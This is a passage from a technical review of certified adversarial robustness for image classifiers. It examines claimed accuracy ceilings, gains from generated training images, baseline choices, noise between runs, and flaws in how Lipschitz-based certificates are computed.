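The Bayes error is the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve on a problem. It is above zero when classes overlap, as when a blurred picture could show either a cat or a dog. Zhang and Sun argue that robustness increases the overlap, because a robust classifier must extend each image's label to the neighbourhood around it. This spreads out the distribution of each class, and they prove that the spreading never lowers the Bayes error. An image cannot count as robustly classified if its label is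 uncertain or it lies too close to an image whose label is uncertain.

The proof requires the true distribution of images in each class, which nobody knows. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and Sun estimated it by placing a smooth bump of probability around each image and adding up the bumps. With 3,072 dimensions and only thousands of images per class, the result depends heavily on the width of the bumps, and wide bumps create overlap that the real classes may not have. Their strictest bound also counts an image as lost if its label is at all uncertain. They acknowledge that the usual measure of certified accuracy can exceed this bound, and they derive a separate bound for that measure.

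Results from actual classifiers also conflict with the 67.49% ceiling. Zhang and Sun compare it with a best certified accuracy of 62.84%, which appears to be for an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. Every change within that radius is also within an ℓ2 radius of 0.435, where interpolating between Carlini and colleagues' results suggests that their denoised classifier certifies about 69% of images. Wang and colleagues' adversarially trained network kept 84.86% accuracy under attack at a larger ℓ2 radius of 128/255 (about 0.502). If the ceiling were correct at 2/255, those attacks would have missed adversarial examples for at least 17% of images.

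In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) give a more general reason to doubt such a low ceiling. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each CIFAR-10 test image to the nearest training image of a different class. The smallest distance was 0.220, about seven times the usual attack radius of 0.031. They also proved that if classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that picks the class with the nearest member is perfectly accurate and robust up to r. The measured separation would allow a radius of about 0.11. However, they measured only images in the dataset, and unseen images of different classes could be closer together.

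Prach and Lampert reject explanations of this kind because people are both accurate and robust, so an accurate robust classifier must exist. The human study by Bartoldson and colleagues qualifies this for ℓ∞ changes of 8/255, because some images altered that much really do look like another class. Even so, the limit there appears to be around 90%, more than twice the best certified accuracy of about 42%. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024), a companion to Zhang and Sun's paper, derives a weaker limit for classifiers that only have to be right on most nearby images.

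At an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, the certified accuracy of Altstidl and colleagues' networks levelled off at about 69%. A ceiling on certified accuracy at that radius cannot be the reason, because the largest LipNeXt trained with generated images certified 81.7% of the same test set.

### The generator's own training set

The EDM behind these pools was trained on the same 50,000 photographs as the classifier. A larger pool covers more of what the diffusion model can produce, but it adds no information about photographs outside that set. At some point, the remaining errors come from differences between generated and real images, which more sampling cannot reduce. Bartoldson and colleagues' formula includes this effect, since the loss that remains with infinite data is higher for a worse generator. Wang and colleagues' finding that an EDM trained on all of ImageNet led to a much more robust Tiny-ImageNet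 classifier is consistent with this.

This probably sets an eventual limit for every method, but it does not explain why certified networks reach their limit at a million images. The generator used by Gowal and colleagues was also trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set, and its images were of lower quality, yet adversarial training still improved when the number of images was increased to 100 million.

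Researchers could test how much the generator's training set matters with a fairly modest experiment. They could train diffusion models on 12,500, 25,000 and 50,000 real images, generate a million images with each, and train the same certified network on each pool alone. If certified accuracy still rose by several points with each doubling of the real images, the number of real images would be the main limit, however many images were generated from them.

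### Convergence of training and test loss

Altstidl and colleagues suggest that certified networks level off early because they need fewer examples to generalize. They base this on the convergence of training and test loss in 1-Lipschitz networks, which *Pay attention to your loss* proved. That paper also shows that when predictions must have a margin, the number of examples needed for a given accuracy does not depend on the size of the network. Ordinary networks have no such guarantee. Once training and test loss are equal, more data cannot help, and any further improvement has to come from a lower training loss.

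This agrees with two of their observations, that a million generated images mostly closed the generalization gap and that longer training still helped afterwards. But the theorem describes what happens in the limit and doesn't give the number of images needed. That number could be enormous, since the "No Free Robustness" theorem applies to every learning method, including 1-Lipschitz networks. The limit theorem also assumes that training and test images come from the same distribution. With a huge pool of generated images, the training loss matches the loss on new generated images, but the loss on real test images can stay higher.

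*Pay attention to your loss* shows that a 1-Lipschitz network cannot bring the cross-entropy training loss to zero, because its scores cannot grow without limit. How closely it fits the data depends on the temperature, a number that multiplies the scores before the loss is computed. Raising the temperature lets the network fit rare cases it would otherwise treat as noise, but increases the risk of overfitting. A temperature that works well for 50,000 real images may therefore be too low for 10 million generated ones. Altstidl and colleagues varied network size, training length, dropout and the learning-rate schedule, but did not report retuning the loss for each pool. Doing so would show whether part of the levelling-off comes from the loss function.

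### Network size and training length

The remaining explanation is that the networks were too small, or trained too briefly, to use more than a million images. Training length alone is unlikely to be the cause, because if the larger pools needed more training to help, their advantage should have grown in the longer runs. For LOT, the average difference between pools of 1 million and 10 million images was 0.19 points in the shortest runs and 0.17 in the longest.

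Network size is harder to rule out. Prach and Lampert attribute the diminishing gains of their 1-Lipschitz networks partly to keeping the size fixed, and they note that the more carefully designed network in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* reached 78.1% with about a million generated images. The continued rise they saw with randomized smoothing also fits this explanation, because smoothing places no Lipschitz constraint on the base classifier's layers. Altstidl and colleagues found that size did not affect the levelling-off, but they tested a narrow range of sizes, and their networks were far smaller than the largest LipNeXt.

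In the formula for adversarial training, the best dataset size grows roughly in proportion to network size, so a network thirty times as large would train most efficiently on about thirty times as many images. It is unknown whether certified networks follow the same rule, because the published results for the largest ones do not compare image pools of different sizes. A direct test would be to train the 512-million-parameter LipNeXt for the same number of steps on 1 million and on 10 million generated images.

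## Judging a reported gain

The best SortNet trained with generated images gained 5.28, 2.06 or 1.39 points of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, depending on the baseline, and all three figures are correct. A reported gain can also come partly from changes to the network's design, information from outside data, luck, and errors in the certificate. These effects are rarely large enough to cancel a gain of several points, but many reported differences between networks are much smaller.

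### The choice of baseline

SortNet's best certified accuracy with generated images was 41.78%, from a version trained without dropout for 6,000 epochs. The same version reached 36.50% when trained for equally long on real images alone, and Altstidl and colleagues quote the difference of 5.28 points in their conclusion. But removing dropout and training for longer had both lowered certified accuracy on real images, so nobody who had only real images would choose that version. The study's best SortNet on real images alone kept dropout, trained for 3,000 epochs and reached 39.72%, which makes the gain 2.06 points. The published SortNet had reached 40.39%, so the record rose by 1.39 points.

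The 5.28-point gain is the effect of adding the generated images with everything else fixed. Someone who already had a well-tuned SortNet could expect to gain about 2 points by adding the images and retuning. The 1.39-point gain is harder to interpret because it is the difference between training runs by two different groups. On real images alone, Altstidl and colleagues' best SortNet scored 0.67 points below the published one.

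The next table makes the same comparisons for all four designs, using each one's best result with generated images.

| Network | Certified, with generated | Gain over the same setting | Gain over the design's best setting on real images | Gain over the earlier record they cite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SortNet | 41.78% | +5.28 | +2.06 | +1.39 |
| ℓ∞-distance network | 37.53% | +3.53 | +3.28 | −2.86 |
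| LOT | 69.05% | +4.66 | +4.52 | +3.95 |
| GloroNet | 68.12% | +2.91 | +2.91 | +3.02 |

For LOT and GloroNet, the baseline hardly matters. For the ℓ∞-distance network, it decides whether there is a gain at all.

LOT's 3.95-point gain over the record also depends on which earlier networks are included in the comparison. The record, 65.10%, was the best result on a public leaderboard. LiResNet, which was not on that leaderboard, had already reached about 70% with IDDPM images, as Altstidl and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion.

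A similar choice affects the comparison on ImageNet. Hu and colleagues write that LipNeXt beats earlier work by 3 points at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. That lead is over networks that, like LipNeXt, were trained without generated images. LipNeXt beats BRONet by only half a point when BRONet is trained with them.

### Credit for the images and for the network

CHORD LiResNet raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 70.0% to 78.1%. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* breaks this improvement down by adding one change at a time. The "neck" in the table is the part of the network that turns image features into a single list of numbers.

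| Change, added to those above it | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original LiResNet, with IDDPM images | 70.0% | 41.5% |
| Eight dense layers before the final layer | 73.4% (+3.4) | 43.6% (+2.1) |
| Cholesky orthogonalization in the neck | 74.5% (+1.1) | 44.9% (+1.3) |
| CHORD layers in place of the eight dense layers | 75.6% (+1.1) | 46.5% (+1.6) |
| Better generated images and a higher share of them | 78.1% (+2.5) | 50.1% (+3.6) |

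On CIFAR-10, the new layers account for 5.6 points of the gain and the generated images for 2.5. But when the group trained the final network on real images alone, its certified accuracy was 69.2%, 8.9 points lower than with the generated images.

Both figures are right, but the 2.5-point gain is measured from a baseline that already included generated images. It comes from replacing unfiltered IDDPM images, mixed equally with real ones, with filtered EDM images at three per real image. The 8.9-point gain is measured from training without generated images, and combines 6.4 points from the simpler mixture with the 2.5 points from improving it. Without generated images, the new network would not have matched the old one, which was trained with them.

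Fully dividing the credit between the new layers and the generated images would also require the old network's accuracy on real images alone. The nearest figure is 65.2% for GloroNet-L, a LiResNet with more blocks but fewer channels. If the old network had scored the same, the new layers would have added 4.0 points without generated images and 5.6 points with them, so their share of the credit would depend on whether one added the layers or the images first. This calculation is rough because a different group trained GloroNet-L with its own settings.

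On ImageNet, the order in which the generated images and the other changes are added does not affect how much each contributes. At 36/255, generated images added 3.1 points to both CHORD LiResNet and BRONet, and BRONet led by 2.3 points with or without them. The images therefore account for 3.1 of the 5.4 points between CHORD LiResNet without them and BRONet with them, and the other changes account for 2.3. Lai and colleagues also added those changes one at a time, without generated images. The new loss function contributed 1.3 points, a different pooling layer 0.5, and the BRO layers, which gave the method its name, another 0.5, or less than a tenth of the 5.4 points.

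### Outside data through the filter

Most of these studies claim to use no data beyond the classifier's own training set. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* is an exception because it filtered its generated images with a classifier that had learned its features from 940 million other images. That classifier chose which fifth of the generated images to discard, so it brought some outside knowledge into the training set, although it could not add images or correct labels.

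Most of the gain does not depend on the filter. With equal numbers of real and unfiltered EDM images, certified accuracy rose by 6.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.3 on CIFAR-100, and filtering added only another 0.4 and 1.2 points. The group did not publish an unfiltered result for its best mixture, where the filter may matter more because three quarters of each batch is generated instead of half.

Two later papers used images from the same source:

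| Study | CIFAR-10 images | CIFAR-100 images |
|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues (BRONet) | 4 million filtered images from the Carnegie Mellon group | 1 million images from Wang and colleagues |
| Hu and colleagues (LipNeXt) | from the Carnegie Mellon group | from the Carnegie Mellon group |

Both papers' CIFAR-10 results with generated images therefore also depend on the 940 million images, as do LipNeXt's CIFAR-100 results. Altstidl and colleagues avoid this problem by drawing their images at random from a set whose generator was trained only on the CIFAR training images. Their gains are smaller, but the lack of a filter is not the main reason, because they also kept the amount of training fixed.

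The different images may explain why Lai and colleagues reproduced CHORD LiResNet's result on CIFAR-10 but not on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10 they used the original group's images and got the same 78.1%. On CIFAR-100 they used other images and got 48.4% instead of 50.1%. The same difference in images complicates the comparison of LipNeXt with BRONet on CIFAR-100, where the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt leads by 2.1 points at 36/255 with generated images. Its 3.9-point lead without generated images is better evidence that it is the stronger design.

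The released CIFAR-10 set contains four million images, the number left after the filter removes a fifth of five million. If CHORD LiResNet trained on this set, it saw each generated image about 30 times, rather than the 120 times or more that a pool of one million would imply.

### Noise between runs

Altstidl and colleagues trained each network only once, because a run took one to two days and the whole study took about 5,000 hours on a graphics card. They therefore could not measure the noise of 0.5 to 1 point that they warn about. Their main tables also report the best result from three pools, which favours the networks trained with generated images, since each baseline had only one run.

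Their appendix lists all three pools, so readers can calculate how much this choice matters. Across the 27 CIFAR-10 settings, the best pool beat the average of the three by a mean of 0.16 points and a maximum of 0.55. Using the average instead would lower the gain from 4.66 to 4.61 points for the most accurate LOT network and from 5.28 to 5.19 for the most accurate SortNet.

The three pools also give a rough estimate of the noise. Pool size made almost no difference in this range, so the three runs at each setting are nearly repeats. Their standard deviation was about 0.15 points for the ℓ2 networks and 0.35 for the ℓ∞ networks. These estimates may be too low if the runs shared a random seed, but even a full point of noise could not produce gains in every one of dozens of comparisons.

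The test set is another source of uncertainty because it is only a sample of 10,000 images. When trained with generated images, LOT-L gained 698 correct and certified test images and lost 246. If the networks trained with and without generated images were equally good, each of these 944 changes would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss. We would then expect about 472 gains, with a standard deviation of 15, so 698 is far outside the range of chance. For SortNet, the same calculation gives an expected 825 gains, with a standard deviation of 20, compared with 1,054 observed.

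SortNet's gain of 1.39 points over the published record, or 139 test images, is less certain. If the two networks differed on as many images as the two SortNets above, the choice of test images alone would give the difference a standard deviation of about 41 images. Noise in the two training runs would contribute a standard deviation of about 49, for a combined standard deviation of about 64. The gain is then a little over two standard deviations, so it is probably real but could shrink considerably if the experiment were repeated.

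Many differences between designs are even smaller. With generated images, BRONet beats CHORD LiResNet on CIFAR-10 by 0.2 points at a radius of 36/255, but that is only 20 test images, too few to rank the two. The 1.4-point gap between them at 108/255 is better evidence of a difference.

### Selection on the test set

Choosing which epoch to report by its test accuracy makes the reported accuracy slightly too high. Altstidl and colleagues measured the generalization gap at the best epoch and mention no separate validation images, so they probably chose that epoch by its test accuracy. The effect on accuracy is small, because the best epoch beat the last by less than half a point on average. The effect on the gain from generated images should be smaller still, since they treated networks trained with and without them in the same way.

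Choosing settings by their test accuracy has a similar effect. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* compares several mixtures of real and generated images by their certified accuracy on the test set and adopts the best. Accuracy rises steadily from one to three generated images per real one on both datasets, so the best mixture is unlikely to have won by luck. But the 8.9-point gain is probably a little overstated, because the baseline did not get a similar search. The usual remedy is to set aside a few thousand training images, make every choice on those, and use the test set once at the end.

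### How a certificate can be wrong

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robustness only if the Lipschitz constant used to compute it is not an underestimate. LiResNet and its successors estimate this constant with power iteration, which can give too low a value. Power iteration estimates the spectral norm of a layer's matrix by measuring how much the matrix stretches one vector. The spectral norm is the most the matrix can stretch any vector, so stopping the iteration early leaves the estimate too low.

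Gram iteration approaches the same value from above. It replaces the matrix W with WᵀW and repeats this on each result. After n steps, it takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, then takes the square root n more times. The sum includes every direction, not just the most stretched one, so the estimate is never too low.

The table compares the methods on a matrix that doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, so its spectral norm is 2. Power iteration starts from the vector (0.1, 1), which is nearly perpendicular to the direction the matrix stretches most.

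| Steps | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.015 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.189 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.777 | 2.001 |
| 3 | 1.982 | 2.000 |

Suppose this matrix were the whole network and an image had a margin of 0.38. With the estimate from two steps of power iteration, the image would get a certified radius of 0.151 and count as certified at 36/255 ≈ 0.141. Its correct certified radius is 0.134, so it should not count. Small errors also multiply across layers. If the estimate for each of 20 layers were 1% too low, the certified radii would be 22% too large.

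More iterations reduce the error, and they are practical at the end of training, when the constant has to be computed only once. CHORD LiResNet still needs the estimate for its convolutions, but not for its orthogonal dense layers.

### Flaws in published code

Certificates can also fail because of programming errors. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three exploitable flaws in GloRo's reference code.

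The most serious flaw was a mistake in how GloRo's code rescaled the vector during power iteration, which gave far too small a Lipschitz constant for layers with very small weights. To exploit it, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary digit classifier with no special robustness. They then repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of its last layer, which leaves the predictions unchanged. GloRo's code reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, and the code had certified all 8,682.

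Another flaw made the code certify, at every radius, any image for which all classes had equal scores. An attacker who knows the network can search for such an image, and Tobler and colleagues did so for three datasets, including CIFAR-10. The remaining flaw was a rounding problem that made the Lipschitz constants zero for networks with extremely small weights.

These flaws matter most when an attacker supplies the network or the image. Normal training is unlikely to produce such extreme weights, and exact ties are rare on ordinary test images. But Altstidl and colleagues list the same code repository as their source for GloroNet, so those results are worth checking. Their gains with LOT and SortNet came from other code.

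Tobler and colleagues also wrote a certifier that uses Gram iteration and exact fractions instead of rounded decimals, and they had a program verifier check the proof that it never overstates robustness. On their own CIFAR-10 network, it gave a certified accuracy of 35.95% at a radius of 0.141. This was 0.22 points below the figure from GloRo's unverified code, so that code was nearly right for a normally trained network of this size. However, the verified certifier handles only dense networks with ReLU activations and no bias terms, and it took hours to compute the Lipschitz bounds for this network.

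While preparing *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, the Carnegie Mellon group discovered that the public code for SLL, another 1-Lipschitz layer, did not bound the Lipschitz constant. The SLL paper lists a certified accuracy of 51.3% at 108/255 for its largest network, while later tables by Lai and colleagues and Hu and colleagues list 47.1%, with the same clean accuracy of 73.3%. Correcting the Lipschitz constant could explain the drop, because it would shorten the certified radii without changing any prediction, but the figure may have changed for another reason. If the correction caused the drop, the error had inflated certified accuracy by 4.2 points, which is as large as many of the gains from generated images.

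### Low precision and independent checks

LipNeXt trains in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with only two or three significant digits, which raises a further question about rounding. Brau and colleagues point out that proofs about Lipschitz constants apply to exact real numbers, while a certifier computes with rounded ones.

Rounding can affect a certificate through the matrices and the scores. A rounded matrix is not exactly orthogonal, so it may stretch some vectors slightly. LipNeXt has 32 blocks with two matrix multiplications each, and if each multiplication stretched vectors by 0.1%, the bound for all 64 would be 1.066 instead of 1. For scores between 8 and 16, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.0625 apart, almost a third of the margin needed at 36/255. Hu and colleagues do not state which precision they used to compute the certificates. If they used 32 or 64 bits and orthogonalized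 the matrices at that precision, the errors would be negligible.

Attacks offer a partial check on any of these networks. CHORD LiResNet's developers ran AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, against the version they trained with generated images.

| ℓ2 radius on CIFAR-10 | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 78.1% | 82.3% |
| 72/255 | 66.6% | 76.4% |
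| 108/255 | 53.5% | 69.6% |

Certified accuracy is below accuracy under attack at every radius, as it must be if the certificates are correct. But at 108/255, certified accuracy could be 16 points too high without contradicting these totals. A stricter test would check each certified image, because a single successful attack within the certified radius proves an error.

Apparently nobody has independently re-certified a network trained with generated images. Tobler and colleagues applied their certifier only to their own networks and describe CHORD LiResNet's 78.1% as unverified. Lai and colleagues trained that network again and got the same figure, which confirms that the training works, but they used the same kind of certificate, so their result would reproduce any error in the certificate.

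An error in the Lipschitz constant would affect the gain less than the certified accuracy, because it would inflate the results of both the network trained with generated images and the one trained without. It would distort the gain mainly if the error were larger for one of the two networks. To check this, one could compute a high-precision upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of every layer in both trained networks, then recount the certified images. LipNeXt would be a good place to start, since its layers are plain square matrices and its optimizer already decomposes each of them once per epoch.
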